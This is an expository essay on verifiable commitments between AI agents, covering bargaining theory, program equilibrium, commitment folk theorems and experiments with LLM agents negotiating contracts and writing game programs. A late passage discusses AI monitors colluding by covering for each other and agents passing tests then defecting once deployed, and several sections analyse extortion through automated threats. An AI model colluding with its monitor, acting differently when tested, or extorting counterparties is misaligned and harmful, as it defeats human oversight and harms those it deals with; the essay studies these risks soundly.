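# Verifiable commitments between AI agents: cooperation, threats and ultimatums

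## What makes a threat credible, and what can bind an AI agent

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future actions and cannot undo at will. People commit themselves through contracts, deposits, or public announcements they would be ashamed to take back. AI agents, which are programs that act for someone with little supervision, can also lock money in a program that its author no longer controls, run on a chip that certifies to outsiders which code it is executing, or let others inspect their code. Such a commitment is verifiable if another agent can check, before acting, what it restricts and whether it is binding.

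Some of these tools are already in use. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, describes a project called PAN Network that lets agents find each other's services, negotiate a price and settle the payment. An agent can trade with a stranger if it can prove that it will pay on delivery. The same device may well let it coerce the stranger by proving that it will wreck the deal unless it gets nine tenths of the gains. The central question is whether making commitments easy to make and check mainly helps agents agree or also helps them coerce each other, and which features of a device determine which effect is stronger.

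### Promises, threats and ultimatums

A promise is a conditional commitment to do something the other agent values if that agent complies, such as sending payment when a file arrives. A threat is a conditional commitment to harm the other agent unless it complies, and carrying out the threat usually hurts the threatener too. An ultimatum is an offer that the proposer has bound itself not to improve.

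Extortion is narrower than any of these. An agent extorts another when it gains by a threat that leaves the other worse off than if the threatener had never existed. A seller who says "90 or no sale" has issued an ultimatum, but a buyer who walks away is no worse off than if there had been no seller. An intruder who copies the buyer's files and demands 90 not to publish them is an extortionist, because the buyer loses whether it pays or not.

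Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960) also separates threats from warnings. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would much rather not shoot and the trespasser knows it.

### Empty threats and the ultimatum game

Threats can be hard to believe because, by the time the threatener has to act, the thing it hoped to prevent has already happened, and carrying out the threat only leaves the threatener worse off. Game theorists call a threat empty, or non-credible, when the threatener would have no reason to go through with it.

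The test for an empty threat refines the idea of a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy, a full plan for every situation, and no player could gain by changing its own plan alone. Such an equilibrium can rest on an empty threat, because a foolish plan for a situation that never arises does not lower the player's payoff. Subgame perfection rules this out by requiring the plans to remain in equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, applies the test to a one-off threat. Once the target has refused, the threatener does better by not carrying out the threat, so the threat has no force between rational agents who can foresee this.

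The ultimatum game shows the same thing in numbers. A proposer offers a responder some whole number of units out of 100. If the responder accepts, it gets the offer and the proposer keeps the rest; if it refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the responder announces beforehand that it will refuse anything under 40. "Offer 40" and "refuse less than 40" form a Nash equilibrium: a lower offer would bring the proposer nothing, a higher one would leave it with less than 60, and the responder loses nothing by a plan to refuse offers that nobody makes. But let the proposer offer 1 all the same. The responder now chooses between 1 and 0, and if it cares only about its own units it takes the 1. Its threat to refuse was empty. The proposer foresees this, offers 1 and keeps 99. (At an offer of 0 the responder is indifferent, so whether the proposer can go that far depends on how the responder breaks ties.)

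Decades of experiments show that people typically refuse unfair splits, as the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda notes. Some AI systems might do the same, either because people remain involved in their decisions or because training among other agents has left them with humanlike habits. The 99–1 split is a benchmark for a purely self-interested responder that cannot bind itself, but it poorly predicts what any actual agent will do.

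The proposer's advantage comes only partly from moving first. The rules of the game also forbid a second offer, which commits the proposer to its first one, while nothing in the rules commits the responder to its threat. If the proposer could come back with an offer of 30 after a refusal, it would want to, and its "1 or nothing" would be as empty as the responder's "40 or nothing".

### How losing an option can be a gain

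Outside textbook games, the rules don't supply commitments, so agents must make their own. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains how with the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Claiming that $16,000 is his limit won't help if the seller knows he would pay more. He therefore makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which exceeds the house's value to him, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

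The buyer has gained by making one of his own options worse. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a later note on how he came to this idea, Schelling quoted his own statement that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) reports that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who built much of the modern theory of such games, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

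Schelling noticed a weakness in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. If the third party is willing to negotiate, the seller simply bargains with them instead of the buyer. The buyer can guard against this by betting with so many people that buying them all off costs too much, or by using a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating.

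Threats and promises also differ in who can release the committed party. A threat fails if its target can cancel the commitment behind it, so the threatener must bind itself to someone else. A promise is a commitment to the other party, who may waive it. Schelling's example is the corporation's "right" to be sued, a seeming burden that lets it borrow money and sign contracts.

Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, to see how bargaining would work if people could commit easily. If each side knows the other's true limit, the first firm offer wins. If they deal by letter, both may sign commitments to incompatible terms before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Schelling thought it remarkable that the real world had no simple, universal way to make such commitments. Bargaining therefore depended largely on who could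 commit, how, and with what assurance that the other side would notice. Verifiable commitments between AI agents would bring the world closer to his imaginary society.

### What a threat needs in order to work

Even a perfectly binding threat works only if the target learns of it, believes it, can still comply, and expects to be spared if it complies.

A kidnapper who cannot reach the family gets no ransom, but being out of reach protects a target only if the threatener knows of it before binding itself. Once the threatener is committed, a target who missed the message suffers along with everyone else. The bet and the empty threat concern whether the target believes the threat. To avoid having to comply, Schelling advised, those who expect a threat should do what it would deter before it arrives, or bind themselves to do it. He mentions police officers who write the licence number on a numbered,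 unerasable ticket before they speak to the driver, so that no threat from the driver can make them tear it up.

People tend to forget the last condition. A robber whose rich victim has no cash on him may take a hostage while he waits for payment, but this works only if he can convincingly bind himself to return the hostage. If the victim expects to lose the hostage either way, he has no reason to pay. A working threat therefore contains a promise, so a device that makes promises believable also gives extortionists something they need. Being unable to make a believable promise can also be safer. Under a mandatory secret ballot, a voter cannot prove how he voted, so he cannot sell his vote and nobody gains much by threatening him over it.

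### What the devices bind

There are two broad ways to make a commitment believable. Costly signals work by manipulating costs, while foreclosure guarantees make the unwanted action difficult or impossible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws this distinction in its study of how the United States could credibly promise not to overrun its rivals after gaining a decisive lead through AI. The commitment devices available to AI agents range from fixing a few words to fixing, in principle, everything the agent will do.

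A cryptographic commitment fixes only a message. The agent publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its message and a random number. Nobody can feasibly work out the message from the hash, and the agent cannot feasibly find a different message that produces the same hash. When the agent reveals the message and the number, others can recompute the hash to check that the message has not changed. A buyer's agent could commit to the sentence "my limit is 40" on Monday and prove on Friday that it wrote it, but the commitment would not stop it from paying 50 on Friday or from never revealing the message. Such commitments are useful when an offer only needs to be kept secret and unchanged until it is revealed, as with sealed bids.

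An agent can back a signed offer with a deposit in escrow, say 30 units, which goes to the other side if the agent reneges. The signature shows which key approved the offer. The counterparty can check the signature, the sum and the terms of release, but not how much the agent stands to gain by reneging. If that gain exceeds 30 units, the agent will renege and forfeit the deposit. Somebody must also establish that a breach occurred, and the holder of the deposit can be approached in the same ways as the third party in the house sale. Taking the holder to court brings back the problems of ordinary contracts, which, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes, leave cases unspecified and are costly to enforce.

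A smart contract replaces the holder with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The program holds funds and runs as written. Xia and colleagues model the blockchain as a deterministic machine, in which anyone can compute the next state from the present state and a transaction. Another agent can read the code, see the balance and work out beforehand what each of its own moves would trigger. If Schelling's buyer lodged his bet in such a contract, the seller would have nobody to pay off, provided the code has no clause for release.

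A contract's guarantee covers only what happens on the ledger. The contract can move money but cannot deliver goods, and it depends on an oracle, a feed of outside data, for any fact about the world. Xia and colleagues report a loss of $1.78 million at the Moonwell protocol from a misconfigured oracle. The contract's author may also have kept a key for changing the code, which a careful counterparty will look for. A blockchain's users can together undo what a contract does, although no single agent can. In 2016, Ethereum's users changed the ledger to reverse a theft of about $50 million from a fund called The DAO.

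A trusted execution environment, a protected enclave in a processor, extends the guarantee to computation off the ledger. The processor signs a statement of exactly which code the enclave has loaded. If only that code holds the key to an account, only that code can spend from it, and the code can do far more than is practical in a smart contract, including running an AI model on private data. Other agents can check the signed statement, but they have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have broken Intel's enclaves through side channels, which are traces such as timing that a computation leaves behind. Agents can tell from the signed statement which code will run if any does, but the operator can still switch the machine off. A threat that depends on the machine staying on is therefore only as credible as the operator's resolve to keep it running.

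Two other techniques avoid reliance on the chip maker. With a zero-knowledge proof, an agent can show mathematically that a given model produced a given output, without anyone having to trust anyone else. But Xia and colleagues put the time for one full pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model at just under 15 minutes, and for a smaller model at 150 seconds per token (roughly a word). The optimistic method accepts an output unless somebody challenges it within a set period. It works with larger models, but users have to wait and assume there is at least one honest challenger. In practice, industry has mostly chosen enclaves, which Xia and colleagues regard as requiring the most trust of the three.

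The most ambitious commitment device is an agent whose program other agents can read. If two agents can read each other's programs, each can make its action depend on what it reads. Game theorists have shown that this can lead to cooperation even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma (they call this program equilibrium). This is straightforward when the programs are a few lines long, but reading a program doesn't guarantee how the agent will act. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda describes two robots that play by pressing buttons. Each has read the other's program, but neither has checked that the program's output controls which button the other robot presses. *Conditional Recall* adds that an agent may change its code after the inspection.

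An enclave or a proof can establish which model ran, but a counterparty weighing a threat or a promise needs to know what that model would do in a situation that has not come up yet. Having all the weights of a large neural network is not enough, because the counterparty can test the model on some inputs but never on all of them. Xia and colleagues observe that each generation of agents has been more capable and harder to verify. One can formally check a rule-based trading bot against its specification, but nobody can do that for a 13-billion-parameter language model. They also judge that no current method proves even the outputs of large language models strongly enough for high-stakes autonomous use. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* leaves the model opaque and has agents act through a simple wrapper that binds them to the move they have attested. Ondras checked the wrapper's logic in the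 proof language Lean. For now, binding an agent's money or moves seems more promising than trying to verify how its model will decide.

### Leskelä's taxonomy, and an asymmetry

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) surveys how advanced AI systems might make commitments to one another in a world where none of them dominates. Its taxonomy is broader than the list of devices above because it includes social arrangements.

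| Approach | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent architectures | Agents read each other's inner workings | Trained networks are opaque, and an agent may have rigged its surroundings before the inspection |
| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system judges whether agents mean what they claim | Cost; even a worm's 302 neurons largely defeat human prediction |
| Trust networks | A and C do not trust each other, but both trust B, who vouches for them | Depends on trust that happens to exist already |
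| Automated devices | A simple mechanism reacts to events without further decision | Inflexible, and false alarms can trigger it |
| Delegation | An agent with different incentives bargains on the principal's behalf | The delegate may be as opaque as the principal |
| Repetition and punishment | Breaking one's word costs future business | An agent may behave well until the stakes are high enough |

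Leskelä looked for an approach that would suit many kinds of commitment, work across many AI designs and be worth the resources it takes, and found none that clearly did all three. Her survey predates today's language-model agents, but her points about opacity still hold. They are why simple automated devices, which she thought quite limited, now look more important than the transparent minds that early writers on AI safety imagined.

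Leskelä concludes that promises may be easier to make credible than threats. Verifying a complex agent's intentions takes work on both sides. A trading partner will do that work because it wants the deal, but the target of a threat can refuse to look, and a threatener who expects this has less reason to bind itself. She compares this to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill his hostages. But she makes an exception for what she calls "dumber" mechanisms, which suit destructive threats better than complicated trades. Smart contracts are one such mechanism. They are also public and take very little effort to verify, so a target's claim not to have looked is hard to believe. Refusing to look therefore protects a target when the commitment depends on an opaque mind, but probably offers little protection when it depends on a few dozen lines of public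 code.

Work on agents that can simulate each other supports the same conclusion. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises a 2023 result by Kovařík and colleagues on games where a player can give up some of its payoff to simulate its partner. This ability can bring about cooperation where distrust is the only obstacle, but in other games it can leave the players worse off because it makes new threats possible.

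## Conditional commitments: cooperation and one-sided bargains from the same device

Schelling's house buyer bound himself to one price, whatever the seller did. An agent can also make its commitment depend on what the other side has committed to. Two agents that do this can cooperate when each would otherwise cheat the other.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two self-interested players who meet only once both defect. Each then gets 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both cooperated.

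### Programs that read each other

In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), players choose programs instead of moves. Each program receives the other's text as input, and the programs then make the moves. One such program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). If both players submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium.

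A player who switches to defection against CliqueBot makes it defect as well, whereas in the original game the switch would not change the other player's move. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than to defect.

CliqueBot needs a commitment device only for its promise to cooperate. A self-interested player in this game would defect anyway, so nobody doubts that CliqueBot will defect against programs that aren't copies of it, and Schelling would call that part of its policy a warning.

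CliqueBot is also brittle. Two agents from different developers could both be willing to cooperate and still defect because one program contains an extra space. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces this objection to Peters and Szentes (2012) and describes a remedy that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. His program cooperates outright with some small probability, say 1 in 100. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two copies simulate each other in a chain until one call cooperates outright, and every earlier call then cooperates too. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always defects gets 5 once in a hundred times and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04, so it would do much better to cooperate.

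The other remedy uses proofs. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which Critch, Dennis and Russell studied in 2022, cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. They can find these proofs because of Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. No program can exploit DupocBot, because a sound system proves only true statements and so never proves that a defector will cooperate.

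Small differences in such programs can produce very unequal results. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when it meets DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, so CupodBot gets 0 and DupocBot gets 5. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot gives CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof into another of equal length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves, and since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it is the one that defects. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's.

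Ondras's wrapper binds an opaque agent to the move it attests. Unlike simulation and proof, it doesn't need a program that others can run or analyse. His proof covers games with the payoff order of a Stag Hunt, where each player likes mutual cooperation best and defects only for fear of cooperating alone. With the wrapper, attesting cooperation always gives a player at least as high a payoff as attesting defection, whatever the others attest, and sometimes a higher one. Mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium in which no player can be made better off without making another worse off. The result assumes a truthful oracle, a condition Ondras states explicitly and illustrates with an oracle that fails it. He does not claim the result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player has a reason to defect even against a partner it trusts completely.

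### The commitment folk theorem

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet generalised the idea in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). Folk theorems are a family of results on repeated games, so called because they circulated among game theorists before anyone published them. In the commitment version, players play the game only once, and each chooses a device whose move can depend on the other's device.

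Under the theorem, roughly, any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player can secure alone. An outcome is feasible if some combination of moves produces it, including a combination that the players draw by lot. The payoff a player can secure alone is the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this payoff is 1, because a player who defects gets at least 1.

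The proof extends CliqueBot. Given a target outcome, each device plays its part if the other device is the expected one, and otherwise makes whatever move limits the other player to its floor. A player who submits a different device gets its floor or less, so it has no reason to switch.

The target in this argument does not have to be fair. Suppose A's program defects 60% of the time if B's program always cooperates with it, and defects every time otherwise. If B cooperates, A gets 5 in 60% of cases and 3 in the rest, for an average of 4.2, while B gets 0 and 3 in those cases, for an average of 1.2. Any other program would get B at most 1, so B prefers to cooperate. To give A no reason to switch programs, B's program must cooperate only with this program and defect against all others. If B cooperated regardless, A would switch to always defecting and get 5.

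A could demand a little more. If it defects with probability *d*, A gets 3 + 2*d* and B gets 3(1 − *d*), which stays above B's floor as long as *d* is below two thirds. At that limit A gets about 4.33 and B gets 1. B has the same range of bargains available in its own favour. All these bargains are efficient in the economist's sense, because no other outcome would be better for both players. But the combined payoff falls from 6 under full cooperation to 5.4 in the 60% bargain.

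A has given B an ultimatum by promising to cooperate 40% of the time and binding itself not to offer more. This isn't extortion if the players would otherwise have defected against each other, because B does better under the bargain than under mutual defection. A device that let agents make promises but not threats would still permit this bargain.

Other games allow worse outcomes. Suppose A can knock B's server offline, in which case B loses 10 and A loses 1, and B can pay A either 9 or nothing. B's floor is −10, because A can always cause the outage. The theorem therefore allows an equilibrium in which A's program causes the outage unless B pays, and B's program pays if it reads exactly that threat and pays nothing otherwise. A gains 9 and B loses 9, so B would have been better off without A. Here A does need a device, because its threat would otherwise be empty. The same game also has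 an equilibrium in which A never attacks and B never pays.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. If A and B submit programs at the same time and each demands the 60% bargain in its own favour, both programs defect and both players get 1. If A commits first and B can read the commitment before answering, A can pick the bargain it likes best.

### When agents have private information

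These results assume that each player knows the other's payoffs, but agents that bargain for different owners often won't know them. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example from the study of war. Country 1 proposes a division of some territory, and country 2 either accepts or fights. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes an offer that country 2 will reject if its army is strong, and the two then fight a war that harms both.

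Country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and country 1 could then attack there. So country 2 keeps them out, and the war happens even though both sides could have disclosed everything.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device that chooses its owner's move and decides who may see its owner's private information. Both decisions can depend on the other players' devices. Country 2 could then open its bases to country 1 only if country 1's device rules out the surprise attack. In the general construction, players whose devices match the agreed set disclose everything to one another and play the target outcome. If one player submits a different device, the others share information among themselves, tell the deviator nothing and punish it.

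A folk theorem holds in this setting. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and "interim individually rational". The second condition means that if a player knows only its own private information, the others can punish it in a way that leaves it no better off than the agreement would, whatever that information is. The others must be able to carry out this punishment without knowing the player's private information.

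In an earlier version by Françoise Forges (2013), players could not disclose anything, so an agreement could hold only if nobody would gain by lying about their private information. This rules out many agreements. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that a buyer and a seller with private valuations may be unable to trade both honestly and efficiently. Verified disclosure removes the constraint because nobody can lie. Every efficient outcome above the players' floors then becomes an equilibrium.

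The assumptions are strong. Players start from the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is. They can withhold their information but cannot fake it. Their devices are binding and readable by others, and everyone trusts a common random signal. DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a program version based on Oesterheld's idea, in which programs check whether the others would disclose and cooperate. Its guarantee is approximate. If the program cooperates outright with probability ε, a deviator can gain at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. For ε = 0.01 this is about 2% of *u*.

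An agent that shares its source code may also give away its secrets before its program has agreed to disclose anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents place copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies read each other in full and report only what their devices permit, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out more. They regard the whole scheme as an ideal that the AI systems of 2023 could not meet.

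Better information doesn't make the bargain fairer, because players still have to coordinate on a target. An agent can also refuse to cooperate unless the others disclose their information and give it the larger share.

### A contract that one side can reopen

The folk theorems assume that commitments bind. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side can get around the contract. Their agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, played a seller and a buyer.

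The seller can adapt a piece of equipment to the buyer's needs for $8,000. The equipment is worth $10,000 to the buyer without the adaptation, $22,000 with it, and nothing to anyone else. If the buyer names the price afterwards, it can offer almost nothing, and the seller will accept because it has already spent the $8,000. A seller who expects this will not adapt the equipment. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

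An option contract can solve this problem. The buyer may purchase at $15,000 after seeing whether the seller has adapted the equipment, and otherwise there is no sale. The buyer uses the option only on adapted equipment, so the seller adapts and makes a $7,000 profit. In theory, the original problem returns if the buyer may instead let the option lapse and make a new offer. But people in a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) invested quite often under the renegotiable option, while the agents did not.

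| Contract | What happens after the seller decides | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | Agent pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Buyer names a price | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | Buyer names a price; $15,000 is mentioned but binds nobody | not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | Sale at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | Buyer may buy at $15,000, otherwise no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
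| Renegotiable option | Buyer may buy at $15,000 or make a new offer | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents played 1,440 games, covering 96 business scenarios under five contracts with three pairings of the models. In a further experiment, Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit and still found no investment without a contract or under the renegotiable option, and investment in every game under the binding option. To check whether the models were just repeating a textbook lesson that options protect investment, they also changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option even on unadapted equipment and adapting would only add cost. None of the 48 sellers in those games adapted.

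With two exceptions, buyers who could name a price offered $0 or the smallest positive amount the game allowed, and every one of those games ended in a sale. Unlike most people in ultimatum games, these two models behaved almost exactly like a purely self-interested responder, who would accept 1 out of 100.

The buyer had power in this game because the rules gave it the final say on price. A seller able to bind itself to refuse anything under $15,000 could have countered that power, but neither agent could write its own commitments. The comparison with people is also limited because the human subjects played a different implementation of the game for real money. Still, for agents like these, a contract that the other side can escape seems about as useful as no contract.

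### Contracts that both sides must sign

In a second group of experiments, agents could propose terms that took effect only if others agreed. The earliest of these experiments used reinforcement learners, programs that improve their play by trial and error. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) let such agents agree on payments that depend on their later actions. The form of the contract was fixed for each game, and the agents bargained only over a number in it.

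*Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to GPT-4 agents, which needed no training for it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts that made a defector pay the other player raised total rewards from 20 to 60. In a game where five agents could contribute to a common pot, contracts raised the total from 60 to 84, and the agents reached full contribution in 80% of runs. In one run, an agent refused every contract and contributed nothing, and the others soon copied it. The gains were smaller in Harvest, where agents pick apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. The total rose from 10.32 to 13.72 over five runs, and the apples lasted 18 rounds instead of 13.

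Requiring consent protects the agents who are asked to sign, but not necessarily anyone else. Yan and colleagues also ran Harvest with contracts open to only half of the agents. The half with contracts earned 28.6% more than the half without. Their lead shrank over time as the excluded agents began grabbing every apple in reach, even when the experimenters had explained the contracts to them. Total rewards were 11.84, higher than with no contracts but clearly lower than with contracts for all. When the agents could choose their partners and set more of the terms, they did worse, apparently because the extra choices overwhelmed them.

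Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, gave agents more to bargain about. Their benchmark, CT-Bench, is a board game on a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares. Players use up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each leftover chip. On 20 of the 80 boards both players can reach the goal alone, and on another 20 neither can. On the remaining 40, called asymmetric, the red player can get there alone but the blue player needs help.

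Without a contract, players could break their promises to pay for each other's moves. They did so in about a third of cases on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. Wyse and colleagues also let the players negotiate a contract for up to eight turns before the game. One kind of contract listed who would pay for which squares, and a program enforced it. Average joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games, up from 61%.

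A contract in ordinary language did worse than no contract on those boards, at 46%. A judge model read the negotiation and decided at each turn whether the agreement covered a move. The agreements covered about as many squares as the coded ones, usually slightly too few for both players to finish. But agents with these contracts made fewer extra deals afterwards, often on the grounds that they already had one.

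The asymmetric boards come closest to the 4.2/1.2 bargain, because one side can walk away and the other can't. Without contracts, no model found a deal there that left both players better off than playing alone. With coded contracts over squares, the weaker player's reward rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. The two sides took on the same number of squares in 49% of these contracts. The stronger agents seem to have missed a chance to profit from their position, perhaps because they would have had to work out a contract and a new route at the same time.

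The agents did better when the bargaining was simpler. Another contract let players transfer some of the points they earned for finishing, and on 39% of asymmetric boards only one player received anything. Stronger players who used take-it-or-leave-it language received an average of 7.4 points more than they gave. This is a correlation, since the agents chose their own tactics. The ultimatums were also not binding. A player who had said "take it or leave it" could still make a better offer, and if no contract followed, the game continued without one. All six models date from 2025 and played only against copies of themselves, so stronger models or pairs of different models might well exploit an advantage more fully.

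None of these contracts lets an agent bind itself alone. A player can refuse to sign, or warn that it will, but it cannot bind itself to punish the other for refusing. The experiments therefore show how well enforceable promises work among agents that cannot make credible threats.

### Which programs do well in a population

Readable programs remove the need for consent, because each player submits its own. Duclaux and colleagues considered eight short programs, including constant cooperation, constant defection, DupocBot and CupodBot, for a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. There were equilibria in which both players always cooperate, equilibria in which both always defect, and a single mixed equilibrium in which each player gets 1.5. DupocBot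 was the only program to appear in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

To see which equilibrium a population would settle on, Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs that were matched at random, with those that earned more becoming more common. The results of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under one answer to that problem, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, and under the other, 95.9% did.

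This is encouraging about defection but provides little evidence about lopsided bargains. All the equilibria they found pay both players equally, and they could hardly have found the 60% program, because their library contained only programs that settle on one definite move against each opponent. Both players also came from the same population, so neither had a stronger bargaining position.

The simulations are more informative about how transparent agents need to be to each other. In a second version, each program received only a probability estimate of which program it was facing. It cooperated if the estimate made it confident enough that the opponent was one it would normally cooperate with. Duclaux and colleagues varied the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the estimate removed, and found that cooperation appeared abruptly. Among programs that required 80% confidence, every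 equilibrium was mutual defection when the estimate removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed an estimate that removed 14%, or 7% if the estimate came from comparing the programs' text instead of their behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

The signal's effect depends on what it leaves out as well as how much it contains. Duclaux and colleagues prove that transparency achieves nothing if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but makes any move the first player chooses. The pure equilibria then produce exactly the same outcomes as in the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an agent on sample inputs has this problem if the agent can tell a test from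 a real interaction, because it can pass every test and defect afterwards.

In the application Duclaux and colleagues consider, the two players are AI systems that people have set to check each other's work. Cooperating there means covering up for each other, which the researchers did not set out to encourage. It can benefit both players while harming the people who rely on them to disagree. A designer may therefore want trading agents to see a lot of each other, but an agent and its monitor to see very little.

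### Agents that write their own programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) removed most of the remaining limits by letting language models write the programs themselves. To test whether models could understand such programs, the researchers first had them read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the class names masked. It still scored 84.2% when every name in the code was replaced by a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Models did noticeably worse on strategies that involve chance, and the 60% program also involves chance.

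In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program could read its opponent's code as it ran. After each generation, the agents saw each other's programs and wrote new ones. There were ten independent runs of ten generations each. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where that helped. The agents also played a game of collecting coins on a grid.

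All three types generally earned most when they faced a cooperative agent. The deceptive agents and the plain payoff-maximisers took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones, and the deceptive agents did not clearly beat their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then modelled how the three types would spread if agents imitated the more successful types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, while in the coin game the payoff-maximisers took over.

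It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. Over ten rounds, players can also punish defection by defecting in the next round. The programs relied most on their opponents' code in the first generation and much less after that, as the agents moved to simple rules based on past moves. A one-shot game would separate the two explanations, because each player could react only to the other's program.

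Only in this experiment could an agent write its own threat or one-sided demand. With these payoffs, a program could have made the 4.2/1.2 offer and defected against anyone who refused it. We don't know whether any did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had GPT-4o label each program by whether it was developed independently, exploited a weakness, countered the opponent, copied it or tried to mislead it. A demand backed by a punishment fits none of these labels well, because it doesn't exploit a flaw in the opponent's code or mislead anyone.

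The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a mild test of threats, because the punishment is the move a selfish player would make anyway. The server outage is a harder case, because the threat works only if a commitment device backs it. None of these experiments let an agent commit to harming another at a loss to itself, so they don't show whether capable agents would write such threats unprompted, or whether the sellers who accepted $0 for their equipment would also give up 9 to avoid losing 10.

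## How committing first turns an empty threat into a demand

Under the commitment folk theorem, the server outage example has two equilibria, one in which B gives in to A's threat and one in which A never attacks. Which one the players reach can depend on who commits first.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, show this with a small game. Agent 2 has a coin, worth 1 to whoever holds it at the end, and can keep it or hand it to agent 1. Agent 1 can then trigger a nuclear annihilation that gives both agents a payoff of minus infinity. If neither can commit, agent 2 keeps the coin. Agent 1's threat is empty because carrying it out would mean choosing annihilation over a payoff of 0.

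Now suppose that, before agent 2 moves, agent 1 can deploy a program that automatically triggers the annihilation if agent 2 keeps the coin. Agent 2 hands it over, because it would rather have 0 than be destroyed. The payoffs, with agent 1's listed first, change from (0, 1) to (1, 0). This is extortion, since agent 2 would still have its coin if agent 1 had never existed. Agent 1 doesn't need a program to guarantee that it will spare agent 2 in return for the coin, because once it has the coin, it has no wish to destroy anything.

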